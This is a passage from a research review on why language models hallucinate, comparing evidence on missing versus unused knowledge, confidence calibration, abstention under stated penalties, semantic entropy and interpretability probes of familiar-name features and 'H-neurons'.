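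Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were made with certainty above the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Combined with the error rates for ordinary prompts, this means that a model gave a confident wrong answer to somewhere between 0.3% and 5% of the questions about known facts. These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 5% to 14%.

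A higher answering threshold could stop only the low-certainty errors. These made up most of the errors on known facts in every comparison, but many right answers also had low certainty, so the threshold would block some of those too. Mistral's chat version was more certain when wrong than its base version. About a fifth of the chat version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher, while about a fifth of the base version's had a probability of 0.5 or higher.

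The largest model in these tests had 27 billion parameters, and the researchers used prompts chosen to provoke errors, so the error rates may not match those in ordinary use. They also counted any reply that differed from the expected answer as a hallucination, so saying "I don't know" would have counted as one.

### Does rewording recover knowledge or allow more guesses?

Kim and colleagues require much less proof. They reworded each question up to 30 times and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. Their models were Llama 3.1 8B, which also appears in *HACK*, and Gemma 3 12B, and their questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The wrong answers divided as follows:

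| | Answer-only instructions | With an invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion (some version gets it right) | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Confabulation (every version gets it wrong, with no sign of doubt) | 36% | 4% |

A question goes in the middle row if the model answers no version of it correctly and admits doubt on at least one. The model may therefore have answered the original question with a confident falsehood and admitted ignorance only when invited to. That first answer was still a hallucination in the sense used here, even though it appears under uncertainty in the table. The confabulation figures are upper limits, because another rewording could always produce a correct answer.

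More than half of the errors were on facts the model could produce, compared with a tenth or less in *HACK*. Most of the gap is probably due to *HACK*'s stricter criterion, which required six right answers out of six. Here one right answer was enough, and the model could have gotten that by luck.

If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 79% in thirty. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out accidental hints, but a right answer could still be luck. They report that for a typical semantic illusion, Gemma gave the right answer on only 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%.

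Whether being right 17% of the time is evidence of knowledge depends on the question. Someone guessing blindly which of the five oceans contains a certain trench will be right 20% of the time, so 17% would show nothing. Someone guessing a stranger's birthday blindly has only about an 8% chance of being right even once in thirty attempts, so five correct answers would be almost conclusive. Many real cases probably fall in between. A model may know enough about a composer to narrow the choice to six or seven names, one of which is right, and then pick one. It has some relevant knowledge, but a person in that position would say they weren't sure.

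The six-out-of-six test has a different weakness, which is that a model would usually pass if its most likely guess happened to be right. Fewer than 6% of the questions in *HACK* produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, so asking six times was not much different from asking once. Mistral, for example, placed the Java Trench correctly in the Indian Ocean and then, when told to be factual, in the Pacific. It may have had the right answer and failed to use it, or switched from one guess to another.

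*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), from Google Research and the Technion, applied a stricter test to 13 models, including some of the best then available, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and required a majority of the gradable ones to be right, so one lucky answer did not count. A fact was "encoded" if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions about it without the passage, two of which asked about it in reverse. For instance, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

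GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without writing out any reasoning first. Missing knowledge can therefore explain at most about a fifth of those failures. Reasoning first let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse on the reverse versions than on the direct ones, so they could recognise answers they could not produce.

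Models make errors most often on rare facts, as the knowledge-gap view predicts. But Calderon and colleagues found that the best models had encoded nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones. The share encoded differed by only a few percentage points, though the share recalled often differed by more than 25. A high error rate on rare facts is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems.

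The design does make recall failures look common. A model that reliably answered three of the four questions but failed the fourth still counted as not knowing the fact. The introductory passage could also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess. Wikipedia is also the kind of text developers are most likely to train on, so we can infer little from the 95% to 98% figure about facts such as the birthdays of private individuals or the meaning of an obscure abbreviation like PGGB.

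### Two scientists and two facts

A model can also have all the facts it needs and fail to put them together. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of very similar scientists. Each question described someone who could be either of the two, then added a fact that ruled one out. One described a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model had to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had won the prize. A model that answers both questions correctly has the facts it needs to choose Witten.

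Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to do little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist 699 times, an error rate of 24%. It had answered both factual questions correctly in 424 of those cases (61%) and both wrongly in 9 (1.3%). Hu and colleagues treat the share of errors with both facts wrong as the measure of complete ignorance. Across the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, this share was highest for DeepSeek's reasoning model, at 5.5%.

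That measure understates how often Claude lacked the facts it needed. One of the two factual questions always has the answer yes and the other no, so a model that knew nothing about either scientist and always replied "no" would get exactly one right every time and would never count as completely ignorant. Claude got exactly one right in 266 of its 699 errors. In those cases it had given the same reply about both scientists, which doesn't help in choosing between them. If we add the 9 cases where it got both wrong, Claude lacked the facts it needed in 39% of its errors.

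The 61% figure is better supported. If Claude had guessed at random on the factual questions, it would have got both wrong about as often as it got both right. It got both wrong on only 25 of the 2,925 questions, so lucky guesses can explain few of the 424 errors. When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, Claude made 5 errors instead of 699, which means it could compare the two once it had the facts. With more reasoning but no profiles, its error rate on questions where it knew both facts fell from 19% to 2.6%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with more reasoning.

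Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts, in which a strong association from training, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can outweigh the detail that rules Einstein out. Their results contradict the simplest version of this explanation, a bias towards famous names. Claude was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and 34% of the time otherwise. They suggest that narrower associations are responsible, such as one between a person and a university, but they could not measure these without access to the training data.

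The 61% may not apply elsewhere. The researchers picked the pairs that were easiest to confuse from more than 9,000 scientists, and the deciding fact was often something a person had not done. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have favoured it in the comparison. Above all, the model had to choose between two people, one of whom was the correct answer. A chatbot that invents a court case has no such options to choose from and could have declined to answer. Hu and colleagues say their conclusions do not cover failures to abstain or answers invented because the model lacked the knowledge.

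They found the same pattern in 500 everyday choices where the question contained everything the model needed. In one, a mechanic is waiting to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model must decide whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. However, these errors are lapses of reasoning, and few people would call them hallucinations.

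### Unused knowledge is still a competence problem

These experiments show that models sometimes make things up even when they have the facts. The evidence is strongest for the scientist questions and the Wikipedia facts, where luck is an unlikely explanation. But failing to use a fact isn't evidence of a bad disposition. A student who can't recall a learned formula in an exam has a memory problem, and one who applies it to the wrong quantity has a reasoning problem, but neither has a problem with honesty. Simhi and colleagues call errors on known facts "dishonest", borrowing a term for answers that conflict with a model's own beliefs. However, a wrong answer after a different lead-in doesn't show that the model had the right answer available when it replied.

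Missing knowledge and unused knowledge need different fixes, because more reasoning or a better question may help a model recall a fact it has but can't supply one it lacks. In either case, though, the model then gives its wrong answer or declines to answer, and it may give the wrong answer because it misjudges what it knows or is willing to answer at low confidence.

We can't learn about that last step from most of these experiments, because they gave the model no useful way to decline. *HACK* would have counted "I don't know" as an error, Calderon and colleagues left such replies out of their scores, and the scientist questions required a name. Kim and colleagues did invite the model to admit ignorance, but their labels don't show how often it also did so on questions it could have answered.

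In the scientist experiment, Hu and colleagues also asked models for a confidence score out of 100, which offers one clue about whether a model could have known when to decline. With little reasoning, Claude averaged 72 when it was right and 62 when it was wrong. DeepSeek's chat model averaged 85 in both cases.

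## Whether models can tell what they do not know, and act on it

A gap in confidence like Claude's is useful only if it is reliable and the model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers can test these conditions separately. They check reliability by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. To see whether the model acts on low confidence, they tell it the penalty for a wrong answer and record which questions it still answers.

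### Asking a model whether it is right

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which tested two ways for a model to predict its own correctness. In P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true, and the probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence. In P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model learns to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

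Farquhar and colleagues later tested versions of P(True) and P(IK) on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a simplified form of P(IK), where 0.5 is chance, so these models had limited self-knowledge. P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The simplified P(IK) got worse when the questions differed from its training questions, which is a serious weakness in a warning system.

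The usual reference on calibration is OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), which found that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened after post-training. This damage may be superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until they adjusted its temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities. Raising it makes the model less sure of every answer but doesn't change which one it prefers. Post-training can therefore exaggerate a model's confidence without erasing the information it carries about which answers are likely to be right.

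*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* updates the GPT-4 result with four families of small open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. It measures overconfidence as the average probability a model gives to its chosen option, minus the model's accuracy. Overconfidence rose by about 9 percentage points between the stage that trains on sample conversations and the stage that trains on preferences between replies. The paper also cites other 2026 work in which later training sometimes made confidence more informative and sometimes less, so the pattern isn't universal.

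The confidence that models state in words has often been worse. Kalai and colleagues note that in mid-2025, when no model had reached 30% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, most had a calibration error above 70%. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so these models stated near-certainty about answers that were mostly wrong. They add that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

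### Measuring disagreement between answers

A model can also reveal uncertainty by changing its answer when asked the same question again. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Anyone who saw the three replies together would know not to trust them, but a user normally sees only one.

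Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues introduced, turns this kind of disagreement into a number. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Seven replies name KRAS G12C, in various wordings, and three name KRAS G12D. A second language model then compares the replies and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. This leaves two groups, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is a group's share:

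−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

Ten replies with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and ten incompatible replies give ln 10, or about 2.30. A system can decline any question whose entropy exceeds a chosen cut-off.

The method depends mainly on the grouping step. Without it, ten phrasings of one correct answer would look like ten different answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that entropy over exact wordings had an average AUROC of 0.69, against 0.79 for semantic entropy. Their main version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave its replies, but counting replies worked about as well, so the method also suits models whose probabilities are hidden. For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, split these into 150 factual claims, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. Disagreement among GPT-4's new answers predicted false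 claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as systematic mistakes in reasoning or misleading answers learned in training. If a model repeats a popular myth ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero. The method also raises false alarms. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the grouping step treated these as different answers, and the method flagged a confabulation.

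Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the order of the replies can also change the entropy. The original procedure compares each new reply only with the first member of each group. Suppose the judging model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three form one group and the entropy is zero, but if A comes first, C starts its own group and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du avoid this by letting a reply belong partly to several groups.

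Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "don't know they know what they don't know". The second half of that conclusion matters more for the diagnosis, because an entropy score comes from ten runs, and a model writing a single reply may have no access to what it would have written in the other nine. A high AUROC therefore shows that a researcher can use the model's outputs to predict its errors, but not that the model could have acted on the same information.

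### Telling models what an error costs

To find out whether models act on their uncertainty, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, a format they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. In the prompt, they expressed each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining. With a penalty of three, for example, they told the model that abstaining would count as 75% correct and that it should abstain if it was less than 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, they told it never to abstain. They also asked every question without a scoring rule.

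They ran each condition with and without the consistency check, which abstains when a model's two answers to a question disagree. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so in the stated no-penalty condition the model instead picked the better of its two answers. In the table, the number before each arrow is the average score for a single answer, and the number after it is the score with the check.

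| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

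With one exception, each model declined to answer more often whenever the stated threshold went up. Stating a one-point penalty also improved every model's score at that penalty, and Grok's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. When the question included the rule, the check helped at every penalty, including zero, so a developer would no longer have to give up accuracy to adopt it.

Claude's scores are also evidence of self-knowledge. With no rule stated, it answered 37% of the questions correctly. Its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer was 0.07, so it must have been wrong on about 30% and declined the other 33%. When the prompt told it never to abstain, its accuracy rose to 46%. If its earlier answers stayed much the same, the 9-point gain came from questions it had previously declined. It therefore got about 27% of those right, compared with 55% of the questions it had chosen to answer.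 It was declining the harder questions, though it also withheld a fair number of right answers. With no rule stated, the other three models declined between 1% and 7% of the questions.

At penalties of three and nine, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that a model made more than one error for every three right answers, so fewer than 75% of its answers were right. At a penalty of nine, it means that fewer than 90% were right. The models had instructions to answer only when their confidence was above those levels. All four date from 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

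### Poor self-knowledge, or a threshold that moves too little?

A model that scores below zero must be overestimating its chance of being right or failing to apply the rule. Being unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones limits how far above zero it can score, but isn't enough to make the score negative. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and can't tell which. If it estimates its chance of being right at 60% on every question, then at a penalty of three it should decline them all and score zero. It falls to −0.60 only if it answers everything.

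The published scores suggest that Gemini, at least, could have done better. With no scoring rule stated, the consistency check left it with 61% of all questions right and a score of 0.52 at a penalty of one, so it answered about 9% of them wrongly and declined the rest. At a penalty of three, the same replies would average roughly 0.34 (0.61 − 3 × 0.09). The check took no account of the penalty, yet this is better than the below-zero score Gemini got when it was told the penalty was three and answered only once. With the check, the same calculation gives GPT-5 a score of about zero and Grok and Claude scores below zero.

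This still doesn't show that Gemini failed to use information it had, because the filter compared its answer with a second one that Gemini didn't have when deciding whether to respond.

A better test would require the model to answer every question, and record its confidence in each answer and its decision at every penalty. The researcher could then look for a confidence level above which more than 75% of answers are right. If there isn't one, self-knowledge is the limit. If there is, the researcher can use it as the threshold in place of the model's own decisions, and a score that then rises above zero would show that the fault lies in those decisions. The researcher could also tell the model how likely its answer is to be right and see whether it follows the rule. That requires no self-knowledge, so any failure must lie in how the model applies the threshold.

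*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports almost the same measurements for 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 trivia questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question, as the four larger models had. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them decline less often, by 5.5 percentage points. On up to 40% of the questions, one version made decisions inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence, such as declining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

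Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" did change their behaviour. At the 75% threshold, it raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With the line included, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed that share by less than one percentage point. The models were reacting to the wording and not to the stakes, so a researcher who looked only at how often they declined might have credited them with great caution.

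The clearest result came from the test that supplied the probability, where the models failed to apply the threshold even though they did not need to judge their own knowledge. The researcher showed each model its own earlier answer to one of 50 questions, stated a probability that the answer was correct, and asked the model to use the rule to decide whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. A model that followed the rule loosely, shifting gradually from abstaining to answering around the right threshold, would score about 0.22.

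Their self-knowledge was also weak. The models answered questions only about 6 points more often when their stated confidence exceeded the threshold, and this difference was no longer detectable with a different grading method. Applying a threshold to P(True) from outside, after correcting its scale on questions with known answers, clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. When the correction came from one question set and the test from another, the outside threshold did worse than the line at 75%. These small models have both faults, but the evidence is stronger for their failure to apply the threshold.

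Larger models seem to apply a stated threshold better, but still imperfectly. The same paper describes work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that large models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but did not follow it exactly. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which would be right only if it had less than a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly on nearly half of them. We would expect too much caution at low thresholds and too little at high ones if the threshold a model actually applies moves less than it should.

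A threshold that barely moves may reflect limited competence rather than indifference to errors. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that leading models made better choices when the researchers separated the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. If a model can do each step but not all of them at once, it has partly a competence problem, even though the problem shows up in its policy.

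Training can recover some of the missing self-knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release, without changing the answers themselves. One used the model's own P(True) score, corrected for scale. The other used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of its past answers, each marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the trained copy released answers to 31% of the questions, compared with 20% for the P(True) score, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23%.

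The copy was given only the question and the proposed answer. Evidence about which answers were wrong was therefore available without reference material, and P(True) had missed some of it. On a second set of questions, drawn from Google searches, the trained copy also beat P(True) but scored lower than it would have by declining every question. A model can apparently learn to recognize what it does not know on one kind of question without learning to do so in general.

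### Questions the model should not be able to answer

All of these tests use ordinary factual questions, where a model may or may not know the answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, instead wrote 3,000 questions that a model should usually be unable to answer, with 750 of each type:

- questions about people, places, works or concepts that the researchers had invented
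- questions about events after the model's training data ended
- questions about true but very obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer, leaving the word "[REDACTED]"

The researchers put the questions to 14 models with search and extended reasoning switched off. Software sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, and unqualified answers that were right or wrong. The researchers also asked for a confidence score in a follow-up prompt. The "Epistemic Honesty Quotient" combines the share of replies that abstain or hedge (weighted 30%), the share that avoid an unqualified falsehood (45%), and calibration on unqualified answers (25%). The researchers set these weights by their judgement of what matters.

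| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unqualified false answers | Calibration error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 14% | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 42% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 74% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 37% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 70% | 0.31 |

These five cover the full range, from the highest combined score to the lowest. Claude models took the top four places. Models that declined to answer more often were not consistently better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more often than any other model, but its confidence in the answers it gave was a poor guide to whether they were right. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly everything, yet had the second-best calibration of the 14 models.

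The redacted documents provide the best evidence because the researchers ran a control, putting the missing value back into 259 of them and asking again. Across the models, 96.6% of replies abstained or hedged when the value was missing, and 99.2% were correct when it was present. In the signal-detection terms used earlier, that is a sensitivity of about 4.2, twice that of the hypothetical Model B. However, the documents mark the missing value with "[REDACTED]", and a gap in a model's memory has no marker as visible as that. Doing well on the documents also didn't predict doing well on the invented entities. Amazon's Nova Pro came first on the documents but tenth on the entities.

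The other question types have no such control. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on restraint by declining everything. The Claude models' results on invented people might therefore reflect recognition that the person doesn't exist, a general reluctance to answer, or both. Asking about real people of similar obscurity would help separate these explanations. Models could also answer some of the questions about obscure facts, giving correct answers without qualification to 24% of them.

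Two people classified 560 of the replies by hand and agreed closely with each other. Compared with their labels, the automatic sorting missed many hedges and understated restraint by about 14 percentage points. It understated restraint less for the Claude models than for the others, so it exaggerated the Claude models' lead. With the human labels, the same four Claude models still ranked highest, and no model moved more than three places.

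The confidence scores are also hard to interpret when a model abstained. The follow-up prompt told models to report zero if they had given no answer, but they did so after between 7% and 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some models reported 95% or more, apparently rating confidence in the decision to abstain. The researchers therefore calculated calibration only on unqualified answers.

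A test like this can measure how often a model makes things up when no answer is available, and the large differences between models are hard to explain by reading ability. GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly on all 259 of the restored documents and still ranked twelfth of 14. The test can't show why a model makes things up. A model that describes the career of a chemist who never existed may have failed to detect that the name was unfamiliar, or may have detected this internally and written the biography anyway.

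## What happens inside a model when it makes something up

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, to see whether it distinguishes a name as unfamiliar before the model makes something up. They have found signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing those signals can make a model decline a question or invent an answer. It has been much harder to show that the model relies on the same signals when researchers leave them unchanged.

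### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every piece of the text. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. A probe estimates a property from such a list, such as whether the coming answer will be wrong.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers because many are active only on one kind of content. To steer with a feature d, researchers multiply it by a chosen strength α and add the result to the list x. The model then continues with x + αd instead of x.

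A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, and successful steering shows that changing the pattern can change the reply. Neither shows that the pattern produces the reply in normal use.

### A signal for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had two Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest. They then searched for features that were active at the end of names in one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the non-existent player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

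The researchers found these features in the base model, but steering with them changed how the post-trained version behaved. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also one about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the familiar-name feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. Post-training therefore seems to have tied declining to answer to a distinction the model had already learned from predicting text.

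This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that nothing inside a transformer corresponds to ignorance. But it covers only names, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact the user wants.

The unfamiliar-name feature also affects recall. Later parts of the network retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they attend less to an unfamiliar one. Strengthening the feature reduced that attention even for familiar names. Steering with it may therefore change both what the model can retrieve and its tendency to answer.

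Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error inside a post-trained model on questions it answered rather than declined. In the older Gemma 2B, they found a feature whose strength, measured before the answer began, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model therefore gave many wrong answers even though its activations already contained a weak but detectable sign of error.

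Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active at the start of any conversation, and features for known entities switch it off. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-entity features suppress the default and Claude answers "Basketball". The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't switch off the "can't answer" features, so Claude declines. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

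The same model guesses when it isn't acting as an assistant. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". It had no more information about Batkin than it did as an assistant, so the difference was in its policy on guessing.

The mechanism can also misfire. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active on Karpathy's name and suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a Karpathy paper too.

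If the circuit is as Anthropic describes it, Claude answered the Karpathy question because recognising the name wrongly turned on its signal for "I can answer this". It did not judge the answer to be doubtful and give it anyway, so the error was poor self-knowledge, a competence fault, although it looks like overconfidence from outside. The threshold for answering may also have played some part, because the known-entity features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. A stricter threshold might have stopped the error, but Claude would then also have declined some questions about moderately famous people that it could have answered.

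This account rests on a handful of prompts to a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal range to get clear effects. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

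### Does the model use the signal it contains?

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, and an ordinary probe did about as well. Steering with that feature did not change when the model declined to answer. Removing 200 selected features had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the answers less accurate. On known entities, another model judged 77% of the answers wrong, up from 62%, and none right, down from 8%.

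Removing the features made the model invent more, even about entities it was supposed to know. Oddly, though, the model had answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly to begin with, so its recall could not fall much further. The comparison with random features had looked statistically convincing, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about such comparisons than as an account of how Qwen decides when to answer.

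Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the original Gemma features matter at the strengths they normally reach. They first reproduced the published effect, in which strong steering raised abstention on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they then set the unfamiliar-name feature near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Pushing the feature far beyond its normal range at the same point in the text raised abstention by 12 points.

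They also paired questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones, copied the signal's value from one question to the other, and measured how much of the usual difference in abstention transferred with it. Besides the two single features, they tested a broader "direction", the average difference between the model's activity on known and unknown entities.

| Signal | Difference reproduced by adding the "unknown" value | Difference removed by adding the "known" value |
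|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unfamiliar-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, familiar-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broader direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broader direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features was clearly different from zero, so the features that steer Gemma so well seem to contribute little to its ordinary decisions. Copying values along the broader directions had a much larger effect. Llama normally abstains 45 points more often on unknown entities than on known ones, and copying the "unknown" value into questions about known entities raised abstention by about 40 points. Because Llama produces these values on ordinary questions, this is good evidence that a familiarity signal can be enough to make it decline. Removing the signal had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

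*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can contain a very clear signal that something doesn't exist and still answer questions about it. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe perfectly separated 50 of these questions from 50 about real things, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The probe may have relied partly on how invented names look. But one part of the network also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, so the look of the names is unlikely to be the full explanation.

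The researchers computed the average difference in the model's activity between questions about invented things and questions about real ones, then steered the model with it. This made the model invent more, even though the difference separated the two groups perfectly. They had more success with a mixture of two patterns, one that promotes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and one that promotes refusals. On 60 new questions about invented things, the share the model declined rose from 27% to 67%. Of 55 questions about real things, it wrongly declined only one.

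The researchers applied the same push to every question, so the information about which things were real must have come from the model. In effect, they raised Gemma's answering threshold, and Gemma then behaved like the hypothetical Model B, declining mainly where it would have been wrong. So on invented entities, this small model had usable self-knowledge, but its threshold was too low.

Invented entities are an easy case, however. Most factual errors involve real facts that a model doesn't know, and the test hardly covered these because Gemma already answered nearly all of the questions about real entities correctly. The same push also had little effect on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

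### Neurons that predict wrong answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, makes the most direct claim to have found a disposition inside language models. The study looked at neurons, the individual units inside each layer. The researchers asked open models each TriviaQA question ten times, then kept 1,000 examples where all ten answers were right and 1,000 where all ten were wrong and the model never declined.

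They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer. They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements, with a penalty for each neuron it used. The penalty eliminated nearly all the neurons from the classifier. The "H-neurons" are those that remained and were more active on false answers. Depending on the model, between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons are H-neurons.

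The researchers tested the classifiers on equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated replies, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares the H-neurons with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA: H-neurons | TriviaQA: random | Invented entities: H-neurons | Invented entities: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 62% | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81% | 61% | 87% | 57% |
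| Gemma 3 4B | 77% | 62% | 72% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 65% | 96% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 56% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 68% | 97% | 70% |

The H-neurons beat the random ones in every comparison except invented entities in Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored below chance. The high scores for invented entities are also less impressive than they look. A faithful reply to a question about a nonexistent medicine has to decline or object, so a classifier can do well by telling refusals from answers. This may be why even random neurons reached 81% in Mistral 7B.

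An accuracy of about 80% also limits how useful the classifier is. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and a classifier is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. It flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 correct ones, so half of its warnings are false alarms. The classifier also reads activity while the model is writing the answer, so its warning comes too late to help decide whether to answer.

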